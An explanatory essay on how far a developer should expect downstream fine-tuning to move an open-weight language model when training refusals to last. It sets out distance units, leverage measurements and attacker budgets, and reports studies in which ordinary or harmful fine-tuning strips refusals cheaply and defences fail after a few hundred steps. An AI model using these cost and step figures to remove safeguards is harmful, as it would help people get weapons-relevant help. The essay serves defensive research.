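# How Large an Adversary's Reach to Assume When Training for Durable Safety

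## What it means to train for safety that survives later changes

Before releasing a large language model, developers train it to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The effects of this safety training often do not last. Anyone who trains the model further can weaken its refusals, on purpose or by accident, even with harmless material. Durable safety training aims to produce a model that keeps refusing harmful requests after such changes. No model can withstand every possible change, so a developer has to decide how large a change to prepare for. This size is called the radius, written ρ, and setting it too small or too large has serious drawbacks.

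### Weights, and how people change them

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities come from the model's weights, usually billions of numbers arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. These weights determine all of the model's behaviour, including its refusals, so there is no separate set of rules that a later user would have to find and delete.

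Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data than the original training used. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the answers the model should give. For each token of a supplied answer, the training program takes the probability p that the model assigned to that token and records a loss of −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats. The program calculates the loss only on the supplied answers, so if none of them contains a refusal, the loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses anything.

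Reinforcement learning does not require supplied answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring program (often a second model) scores each one, and the update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. For safety training, the developer can either supply refusals as the correct answers to harmful prompts or reward the model for declining them. Developers who use rewards usually add a second one for helping with harmless prompts, so that the model does not learn to decline everything.

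Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed for both kinds of training. The trainer leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model runs on W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, which leaves 131,072 numbers to train. That is 1/128 as many, but the damage a LoRA run can do need not shrink in proportion.

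Who can fine-tune a model depends on where its weights are. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when anyone can download its weights freely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer can then neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own computers, and the customer pays to use the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples. OpenAI is ending this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies, such as Thinking Machines with its product Tinker, sell fine-tuning of open-weight models as a service.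 Tinker uses LoRA so that many customers' runs can share the same machines.

A downstream modification is any change that someone makes to a model after its developer has finished safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that safety training is vulnerable to such changes in any model that people can fine-tune, whether or not they can download it.

### What school mathematics does to refusals

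Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned a small open-weight chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems with worked solutions and no safety-related content. They used LoRA at rank 16. The model's accuracy on the math rose from 58.2% to 68.4%. As an unintended side effect, its refusal rate on 420 harmful prompts, averaged over five runs, fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. The share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse therefore roughly quadrupled, from 4.5% to 19.0%.

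Part of this was a general drop in refusals. The untuned model had also refused 19.8% of a set of harmless prompts, and after the mathematics training it refused only 7.3%, which most users would count as an improvement. The effect does not appear every time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after the same mathematics training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions, with the same recipe. So the subject of the training data is a poor guide to how much safety a run will remove. Larger size does not clearly protect a model either. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the larger Llama-3-8B safety training and then one pass through GSM8K, and its average rate of harmful compliance over four tests rose from 0.47% to 16.66%.

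*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal signals before and after harmless fine-tuning. In the tuned model, a signal towards refusal still built up in the later layers, but a signal towards compliance rose earlier and higher, and it determined the output. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening cut harmful compliance by 50% without retraining, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests, but this recognition no longer reliably led to refusal. In the worst case, harmful compliance reached 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. LoRA reduced the loss of safety on small datasets but helped less on larger ones. When refusal depends on such a fragile connection, a modest change to the weights can disable it, and durable training tries to remove this sensitivity.

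### The objective

Let θ stand for the weights that the developer releases and θ′ for the weights after somebody's modification. Let S(θ′) be the safety score of the modified model, for instance the share of harmful requests that it refuses, and let d(θ′, θ) be the distance between the two models in some unit. The developer wants

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\theta'\,:\;d(\theta',\theta)\,\le\,\rho}\ S(\theta')$$

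The inner part of the formula is the lowest safety score among all models within distance ρ of a candidate θ. These models form the assumed set, known in robust optimization as an uncertainty set. The lowest score is the candidate's worst-case guarantee, since no modification in the set can push safety below it. The outer part is a maximum over candidates, so the solution is the candidate with the highest guarantee.

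Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on ρ. Suppose model A refuses 97% of harmful requests as released and model B refuses 94%. After the worst modification within some moderate distance, A refuses 70% and B refuses 88%. A developer should release A if they expect no modifications and B if they expect moderate ones.

At ρ = 0 the assumed set contains only the released model, so the inner minimum disappears and the objective becomes "maximize S(θ)", which is ordinary safety training. As ρ grows, the guarantee can only fall or stay the same, because each larger set contains all the smaller ones. With no limit on ρ, the set contains every model the architecture can express, including one that complies with every request. The minimum is then zero for every candidate, including A and B, so the objective ranks them all equally.

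The inner minimum treats whoever modifies the model as an opponent who finds the most damaging change within reach. A company that tunes the model on mathematics is not looking for that change and will usually do less harm than the guarantee allows for. The formula also leaves out helpfulness, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score. Any usable version must also reward helpfulness or penalize the model for moving too far from a useful starting point. Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), from *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026), uses such a penalty, with distance measured by KL divergence.

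### KL divergence, with numbers

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The result is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here P is the modified model and Q is the original.

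Take a harmful prompt with two possible outcomes, refusal and compliance. The original model refuses with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05. After fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20. Then

$$0.80\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.95}+0.20\,\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05}=-0.137+0.277=0.140\ \text{nats}$$

Putting the original model first and the modified one second changes the result for the same pair to 0.094 nats. The table shows the first calculation for other modified models, all starting from a refusal rate of 95%.

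| Refusal rate after modification | KL divergence from the original, in nats |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.021 |
| 80% | 0.140 |
| 50% | 0.830 |
| 0% | 3.00 |

The table gives worst-case guarantees when read from right to left. If the assumed set is everything within 0.140 nats, this model is guaranteed to refuse at least 80% of the time. From 3.00 nats upwards, the guaranteed refusal rate is zero. The 3.00 figure is ln(1/0.05), where 0.05 is the original model's compliance rate, so it depends only on that rate. An original model that complied 1% of the time would be 4.61 nats from total compliance.

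Real responses have many tokens, and the divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of each token's contribution. Researchers often report per-token KL, which compares the two models' next-token distributions and averages over the tokens of a response. This averaging makes large changes look small. The example model becomes one that always complies after a change of 3.00 nats, which can be as little as 0.03 nats per token over a 100-token response.

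### Two ways of getting the radius wrong

Suppose that the developer of the example model settles on a radius of 0.021 nats and so has a guarantee of 90%. A customer's fine-tuning run then moves the model by 0.140 nats, and refusals drop to 80%. The guarantee is still true, but it doesn't help here because it never covered that run. When the radius is too small, real modifications fall outside the assumed set, and the developer may not find out, since the model passes every test made inside the set. If the weights are open, the developer also can't recall the model. Even a small dataset can have a large effect, as Guo and colleagues showed with 100 harmless examples. The risk is greater when the modifier intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fewer than 100 examples have been enough to reverse techniques designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

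Training with too large a radius protects the model against modifications that nobody will carry out and lowers its nominal performance, which is how well it does when nobody modifies it. It may refuse more harmless requests or be less capable. Shang and colleagues give a sense of how large the loss can be, though their comparison involves no explicit radius. A 1.7-billion-weight model with safety material built into its original training complied with 0.80% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 14.16% for its conventional counterpart, but it averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.00%. A third model, which learned its safety from the first, averaged 48.20% on the ability tests and complied with 5.16% of harmful requests. Some of the first model's loss therefore came from the method, and durability itself may reduce ability less.

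Past a certain point, a larger radius stops adding protection. The table shows the extreme case, where the guarantee reaches zero, but trained models can show a milder form of this well before then. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran an FRPO experiment in which mathematical skill stood in for safety as the thing to preserve. After later fine-tuning on code, accuracy was 42.3% with no assumed radius, 64.5% at a middle setting and 54.6% at the largest radius they tried.

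A developer can see lost helpfulness in its own tests before release, while missing protection shows up afterwards, mostly in copies of the model held by other people. A developer under commercial pressure will therefore probably lean towards a radius that is too small.

### The order of the decisions

Before picking a value for the radius ρ, a developer has to decide whose modifications the safeguard must survive, because a customer with a mathematics dataset and an attacker with the downloaded weights have very different reach. The developer then has to choose a unit of distance, since "within ρ" has no meaning without one. With that unit, the developer can measure drift, the distance that a particular fine-tuning run moves a model, and see what radius ordinary use would require. Researchers in robust optimization faced the same choice long before language models existed, and they have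 results on how much protection a limited radius provides. After these steps, the developer can build the radius into training, either through an objective over all models within a KL distance or by simulating modifications during training. The developer still has to weigh the protection against the loss of helpfulness, perhaps choosing a different ρ, and then deliberately modify the finished model to test whether its refusals hold throughout that radius.

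## Deciding whose changes the safeguard must survive

Two kinds of customer and two kinds of attacker might modify a released model. An adapting customer has harmless data, while a careless customer's data includes some harmful examples. A small-budget attacker and a well-funded attacker both want to remove the model's refusals. The four differ in what stops them from moving the model further, which determines how a developer can set the radius.

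### Four downstream actors

The adapting customer trains the model for a job, such as solving mathematics problems, and stops when it does the job well. Such training can weaken refusals and also defeat other safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on encyclopaedia articles, using the same settings as in their deliberate attacks. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. Training on the articles did not restore knowledge of hazardous biology in models whose original training data had been filtered to remove it. For the adapting customer, the assumed set has to reach as far as ordinary jobs move the model. It could leave out directions in which such jobs never move it, but a developer will rarely know which those are.

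The careless customer runs the same kind of job on data that nobody has checked. If 1% of an archive of 10,000 support conversations contains harmful answers, the customer trains on 100 harmful examples. Deliberate attacks have undone safeguards with about that many, although here 9,900 harmless conversations dilute them. The learning rate (the size of each update) and the length of the run are ordinary, so the drift may be no larger than the adapting customer's. But part of each update pushes directly against refusals, so the assumed set must include harmful directions even if its radius stays the same. Some durable models also make extra work for this customer. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a model against simulated attacks and warned that harmless users must keep restricted material out of their data, or the tuned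 model may perform poorly.

The small-budget attacker has little money and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), research on such attacks usually assumes at most 250 steps (weight updates) when the attacker trains all the weights, and 2,000 to 2,500 with LoRA. The paper's own attacks come to just under two GPU-hours each, while teaching a pretrained model with no safety training to follow instructions, including harmful ones, would take 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. For this attacker, the assumed set of changes covers any change that a small sum can buy in the most harmful direction.

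*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the well-funded attacker that OpenAI researchers considered when the company was deciding whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. This attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The only thing this attacker cannot do is train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% without harming the model's general capabilities. They assumed that the refusals would be lost, so instead of looking for a radius at which they would survive, they trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity and measured how dangerous it became. The further-trained model remained weaker overall than o3, a closed OpenAI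 model of the time, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### Sampling customers and budgeting for attackers

A customer's drift does not depend on how strong the safeguard is, so a developer can estimate it by running a representative sample of jobs and measuring how far each one moves the model. If the sample has 99 runs and the next customer's run comes from the same population, the chance that it drifts no further than the 95th smallest drift in the sample is 95 in 100. A radius set at that distance therefore has a coverage level of 95%. To include careless customers, the developer can mix harmful examples into some of the sampled jobs. The figure holds only while customers keep their habits, so the developer has to repeat the sampling when those change.

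This does not work for attackers, because an attacker who meets a stronger safeguard can train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, stress that the defender commits to a safeguard before release and the attacker chooses the length of training afterwards. They tested six defences on four open-weight models at three learning rates, training each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr-7B, but it had lowered the model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began.

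Even 3,375 steps is an arbitrary place to stop. The same paper cites a rule from earlier research on adversarial attacks, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The radius therefore has to come from an assumption about how far the attacker's money, data and skill could take the model in the worst direction.

Attackers can also share their results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone with no budget can download a copy that somebody else paid to modify. For open weights, the budget that matters is therefore the largest among people willing to publish their results, which may be far above the typical attacker's.

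### Who can enforce the radius

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training program, so it can keep every customer inside the assumed set. It can cap the number of steps and the learning rate. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, one step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. A cap of 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 therefore keeps every weight within about 0.01 of its starting value, and usually much closer, because successive steps partly cancel out. The provider can also measure the drift and stop the job when it reaches ρ. If ρ is a distance between weights, the provider can instead scale down a change that exceeds it, for example by multiplying a change of size 1.5ρ by two-thirds. The provider has to measure from the original model each time, since three successive jobs that each move the model by ρ could otherwise take it 3ρ away.

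Under such a cap, the worst-case guarantee covers both hostile and honest customers, whatever direction they choose. However, the cap restricts customers whose adaptation jobs need to go beyond it. If the provider sets it at 95% coverage, that will be about one job in twenty.

An attacker who can only upload data and see the outputs is much weaker than one who can read and edit the model's weights, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats them as separate threats. Some defences work only against the weaker attacker. For example, Zloczower and colleagues describe a method called Antibody that varies how much each training example counts while the customer's job is running, so the provider must control that job.

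With open weights, the provider has no such control. *SDD* (2025) points out that anyone who holds the weights can train on any data with any loss function, so limits on training can't be enforced and all the protection has to be in the model before release. The radius is then only the developer's assumption about what other people will do. Some ways of defeating a safeguard don't involve fine-tuning, so no fine-tuning radius covers them.

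*Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies an arrangement between the two, in which most weights are open but the provider protects a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it. This limits what ordinary fine-tuning can reach. But the paper excludes attackers who bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more, and its experiments cover only low-budget fine-tuning. So this approach also depends on an assumption about attackers' budgets. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that researchers do not yet understand how the cost of reconstruction grows with the size of the model or the hidden part.

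### What a budget buys

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run around 500 steps, and most of their test attacks used 64 sequences a step. If each sequence has 512 tokens, one step processes 32,768 tokens and 500 steps process about 16.4 million, roughly one millionth of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. Training on 1% as many tokens as that run would mean 150 billion tokens, or about 4.6 million steps. When an attacker trains all the weights, each token takes about as much compute as it did in pretraining, so these shares of tokens are also approximate shares of compute.

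The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200 each. Those attacks also used 32,768 tokens a step (16 sequences of 2,048), so the budgets above come to about two cents a step for a model of roughly 7 billion weights. Larger models cost more per step.

| Steps | Tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token run | Approximate computing cost |
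|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.4 million | 0.0001% | $10 |
| 10,000 | 328 million | 0.002% | $200 |
| 500,000 | 16.4 billion | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| 4.6 million | 150 billion | 1% | $92,000 |
| 46 million | 1.5 trillion | 10% | $920,000 |

A percentage of pretraining means little without the size of the run. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, so 1% of that is only about 168,000 steps. Their attacks used 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the run. The attacks took 34 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 15,632 for pretraining, so their share of GPU time was about four times larger than their share of tokens, probably because a small job uses its chips less efficiently.

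### The dispute over small budgets

A 2024 forum post, *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, proposed making harmful training impossible, hard or expensive for an attacker with a hypothetical compute budget. A reader asked what budget the post assumed, and objected that a typical experiment, one pass over 10,000 examples, uses very little compute compared with pretraining. The reader argued that a community that wanted an unrestricted model could spend at least $1 million, and that a state or large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The reader saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard at that level of spending.

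The objection mostly describes current defences correctly. An attacker who has paid $10 for 500 steps can reach 10,000 for another $190, so a safeguard that fails between those two points stops almost nobody. Most post-training safeguards are in this position, since the best ones withstood several hundred steps in tests by outside researchers, according to Casper and colleagues.

The larger figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For a 7-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, $1 million is about 11% of the pretraining cost, near the top of the reader's range. But $1 million would pay for pretraining the models in *Deep Ignorance* several times over, so an attacker with that much money has no need to fine-tune anyone's model. According to the reply to the objection, safeguards cannot affect groups able to train from scratch but are still worth having at every budget below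 that. Tamirisa and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute.

The most an attacker would spend to defeat refusals is probably much less than the cost of pretraining. If a comparable model without safety training is available to download, the attacker can teach that one to follow instructions instead. The range in *Token Buncher* comes to between $3,000 and $15,000 at about $6 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the $200 estimate. An attacker with that option would have no reason to spend more than that on defeating the refusals, however durable they are.

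Attackers also need good data and skill, as well as money for computing. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 24,453 biology documents from a collection whose datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make. They expect that getting good data may become the main obstacle for attackers. Their attack went through these documents twice. Training on them for 150 billion tokens would take about 1,000 passes, most of which would probably teach the model little. The shortage of data hinders attackers when the safeguard is that the model lacks the knowledge they want. A model that merely refuses already has the knowledge, so a small set of examples may be enough to get it to answer. Attackers also need less skill than before, since AI agents can increasingly do the engineering.

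*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats safeguards as a way to gain time for other defences. The post estimates that costs fall 1.4-fold a year from better hardware alone and 4.2-fold with better algorithms included. Over three years they would fall by a factor of 2.7 or 74, so a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 or $740,000 to defeat today to keep the cost above $10,000 throughout. The higher figure probably overstates the problem for a model that is already public, since better algorithms mainly make it cheaper to train a new model of the same quality. But even $27,000 is more than 100 times the $200 spent on the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

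The objection concerns attackers and doesn't weaken the case for covering customers. A customer who fine-tunes on 2,000 mathematics problems will not train for another 10,000 steps just because the model still refuses to help with weapons. A radius that covers a few thousand ordinary steps can protect most of these users, even though a determined attacker would get past it for a few hundred dollars. It therefore makes sense for an open-weight developer to base the radius on how far customers' fine-tuning moves the model, treat any extra resistance as an added expense for attackers, and judge the release with the refusals removed, as Wallace and colleagues did.

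## Choosing the unit in which reach is measured

Setting a radius by how far customers' fine-tuning moves a model requires choosing a unit. Researchers have used five: training steps, weight distance, relative displacement, change in internal activations, and KL divergence between outputs. Which of two modifications counts as larger can depend on the unit. In one experiment described below, a model that had lost its refusals had moved less than half as far from the original in weight distance as a model trained on harmless data.

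### Five candidate units

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | The modifier's effort and cost | Step size, data and direction | Whoever runs the training |
| Weight distance | Total movement of the weights | Direction, and the scale of the original weights | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| Relative displacement | Movement as a fraction of the original weights' size | Direction | Anyone with both sets of weights |
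| Change in activations | Movement of internal signals on chosen prompts | Whether that movement affects the output | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| KL between outputs | Change in what the model writes on chosen prompts | Behaviour on all other prompts | Anyone who can get token probabilities from both models |

Steps are easy to count and to convert into money, but they poorly predict how far the weights move. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps with two training methods and three learning rates. The weights moved between 0.032% and 3.7% from where they started, a 115-fold range for the same number of steps. The number format also affects the distance. In runs that kept the weights only in a 16-bit format, rounding cancelled small updates and left 36% to 99% of the weights unchanged. At the two lower learning rates, adding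 a 32-bit copy of the weights to the same recipe moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further.

The weight distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the new and original weights. Dividing it by the norm of the original weights gives the relative displacement, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Neither unit depends on the direction of the change, so a change that removes refusals and one that adds harmless noise can have the same size.

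Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, so they are one step closer to behaviour than the weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well each kind of distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. KL divergence on the digits explained 93% of the variation in forgetting when computed with the modified model first, as it is here, and 96% with the original first. Changes in activations explained 52% to 55%, and changes in weights 34% to 58%. For language models, the KL fit explained 71%. These experiments support KL as a general measure of change, but they did not measure loss of refusal, so they do not establish a radius for safety.

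Sorting whole responses into refusals and compliances also can never increase the KL divergence between two models. The refusal rates guaranteed in the earlier two-outcome example therefore hold for full responses too, no matter how the weights changed.

This works only if somebody measures the KL on harmful prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the average KL over all prompts, which deliberately allows large changes on the prompts of the new task but also allows them on harmful prompts. If 1% of the prompts are harmful, an average of 0.03 nats per response allows up to 3.00 nats on the harmful ones, which is enough to turn the example model from 95% refusal to total compliance. Averaging over tokens causes the same problem within a response, because a few tokens can decide whether the model refuses. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes PACT, a fine-tuning method with a KL penalty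 specifically on safety tokens.

### How much a weight change moves the outputs

Shiromani's study connects weight distance to KL. Before a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, it gives each one a score, called a logit. Let θ₀ stand for the original weights, Δ for a complete weight change and α for the fraction of it that somebody applies. At position t in a text, for small α,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0+\alpha\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}\big)_t\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)$$

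Here π is the model's next-token distribution, p_t is that distribution before the change, and J_tΔ lists how fast each logit moves as α grows. The variance weights each token by its original probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities do not change and the variance is zero. The variance equals ΔᵀF_tΔ, known as the Fisher quadratic form, where the matrix F_t describes how sensitive the output is to each pair of weights. KL is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so the formula has no term linear in α, and halving a small change cuts its KL to a quarter.

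Shiromani computed this form exactly, without moving the weights, over about 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, mathematics and code. Dividing the average by the squared relative displacement gives the KL divergence a change produces per unit of squared displacement. The random baseline is the same quantity for changes that move each weight by an independent draw from a bell curve. Leverage is a change's value divided by this baseline, so a change with a leverage of 1 affects the outputs as much as random noise of the same size.

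The main measurements come from Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, open-weight models with published checkpoints from successive training stages. In the table, preference optimization means training a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The reinforcement learning runs reward answers that a program can check.

| Stage | Updates measured | Relative displacement | Leverage | Random change needed for the same KL |
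|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining | 2 | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 | 0.9–1.0 times as large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 | 2.3–2.4 times |
| Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining | 5 | 0.064–0.15% | 388–1,508 | 20–39 times |
| Preference optimization | 4 | 0.038–0.14% | 378–22,570 | 19–150 times |
| Reinforcement learning after preference optimization | 3 | 0.071–0.11% | 410–665 | 20–26 times |

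The last column is the square root of the leverage, because KL grows with the square of displacement. Tülu-3's preference optimization has the highest leverage, 22,570, so it reaches a given KL with about 1/150 of the displacement that a random change needs. It moved the weights by 0.084% of their norm. A random change would have to move them by about 12.6% to produce the same KL, if the formula held that far. A developer who saw that random changes of 1% did little and chose 1% as a safe radius would have allowed a move almost twelve times as large as the one made by that entire training stage.

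Leverage also changes during a run. The square law applies along a straight line, but training follows a curved path, and leverage fell during nearly all of Shiromani's supervised and preference runs. In one supervised run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 267 at a displacement of 0.024% to 35 at 0.13%. Displacement rose 5.4-fold, which would have raised KL 29-fold along a straight line, but KL rose only about 3.9-fold. In short reinforcement learning runs on school mathematics, leverage stayed roughly constant, at 200 to 320. So no single factor converts a weight radius into a KL radius for every job.

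The training recipe matters as well as the stage. Shiromani repeated the published preference optimization of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, twice and came within 1% of the original's displacement and 4% of its leverage. A plainer recipe from the same starting point had about five to six times less leverage at the same displacement. Most of the gap came from the combination of a loss that adjusts for answer length and batches of 128 examples.

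Leverage figures from different models are not on a common scale, because the random baseline is specific to each checkpoint. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the baseline is 97.7 nats per unit of squared displacement, so a random change of 0.1% has an effect of about 0.0001 nats per token, and a preference update of the same size with a leverage of 177 has an effect of about 0.017. The baseline also moves during training. OLMo-2-1B's preference stage changed the weights by less than 0.1%, yet random changes had 1.68 times as much effect at the end of the stage as at the start. For Pythia-1.4B, the same stretch of pretraining had 3.5 to 5.6 times as much leverage when Shiromani measured it from its end as from its beginning. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline on the exact checkpoint it plans to release. The measurement is quick, since one pass over the test texts takes about 1.2 minutes for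 a model with 7 billion weights on a single H200, a data-centre chip.

None of these measurements involved refusals. Leverage also depends heavily on the text used. The Tülu-3 update had a leverage of 6,192 on encyclopaedia articles and 24,464 on worked mathematics problems. To measure leverage for safety, a developer would have to repeat the calculation on harmful prompts, where the figures could be higher or lower.

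### Safety basins, and what random tests leave out

Random changes were nevertheless an early way of testing durability. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open-weight chat models and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. Refusals held steady near the original weights, in a region the researchers called a safety basin, and then collapsed abruptly as the changes grew. Their VISAGE score averages a model's remaining safety over random changes of up to half the norm of each layer. As released, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B had similar failure rates, 0.38% and 2.5% of harmful requests, but Llama-3-8B had the highest VISAGE score of the four models and Vicuna-7B the lowest. Models with higher scores also stayed safer after fine-tuning.

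Some of the basin's flatness comes from how answers are scored. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found basins when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth slope when they looked at the underlying probabilities. If a model always writes its most likely response, its refusal probability can fall from 95% to 55% without changing the refusal count, and a small further drop then flips the answer. They argue that this explains only part of the flatness, because the sentences a model writes inside the basin often change while the final answer stays correct. Either way, KL can rise a lot before the refusal count changes.

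The same study found with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, over 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the worst direction an optimizer could find, even the smallest change tested destroyed every ability measured. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from the model to its official long-context version behaved like a random one, while the direction from training on Alpaca, the set of general instructions, had a narrower basin. Ten training steps on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly but mathematics and coding scores held up.

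Testing a model with random weight changes makes its safety look more durable than it is, because a random step barely moves the weights in any particular direction. If a random step in d dimensions has length 1, its squared components add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical component along any fixed direction is about 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so a random change of 10% of the norm moves the model along a particular harmful direction by only about 0.00012% of the norm. Even if a million independent directions were harmful, the part of the step lying among them would be only about 1.2% of its length. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, by contrast, specifically moves the weights in harmful directions.

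Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe a narrow safety basin. They defined the alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and the same model without safety training. Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights were moved a long way along this direction, but lost its safety after a short distance along directions from harmful fine-tuning. Those harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063, so harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training.

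They also treat the low cosine as a sign of special structure, because random directions in their comparison averaged 0.0085. This is weak evidence, because the comparison probably did not span all the weights. The formula that Peng and colleagues give for random directions, √(2/(πd)), implies that the average over 7 billion weights should be about 0.00001. The measured loss of safety along each direction is a better reason to think that the basin is narrow.

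### A safe radius from curvature

If random tests are too lenient, a developer can try to calculate the radius for the worst direction instead. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on this radius in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. Let L be the safety loss of the released model θ, τ the highest loss the developer will accept, and Δ a weight change of length ‖Δ‖. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the safety loss. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. λmax is unrelated to the risk parameter λ of KL-based training.

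If the model sits at a point where the safety loss has no slope, the first change in the loss comes from the curvature:

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\;\approx\;L+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\;\le\;L+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$$

The loss stays below τ as long as the right-hand side does. Solving for the length of the change gives the safe radius δ:

$$\delta=\sqrt{\frac{2(\tau-L)}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

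For a single harmful prompt, the loss L can be defined as the negative logarithm of the refusal probability. A refusal rate of 95% then gives L = 0.051, and a minimum acceptable rate of 80% gives τ = 0.223. With a made-up λmax of 3,400, the radius δ is about 0.010. Training that cut λmax to a quarter of that value, 850, would double δ to about 0.020.

The formula fails if the safety loss has a slope at θ, which is likely in practice. A developer who trains for both safety and helpfulness stops where the two objectives balance, and at that point the safety loss alone can still be falling in some direction. In the example, a slope of 17 per unit of distance would shrink the safe radius from 0.010 to about 0.006.

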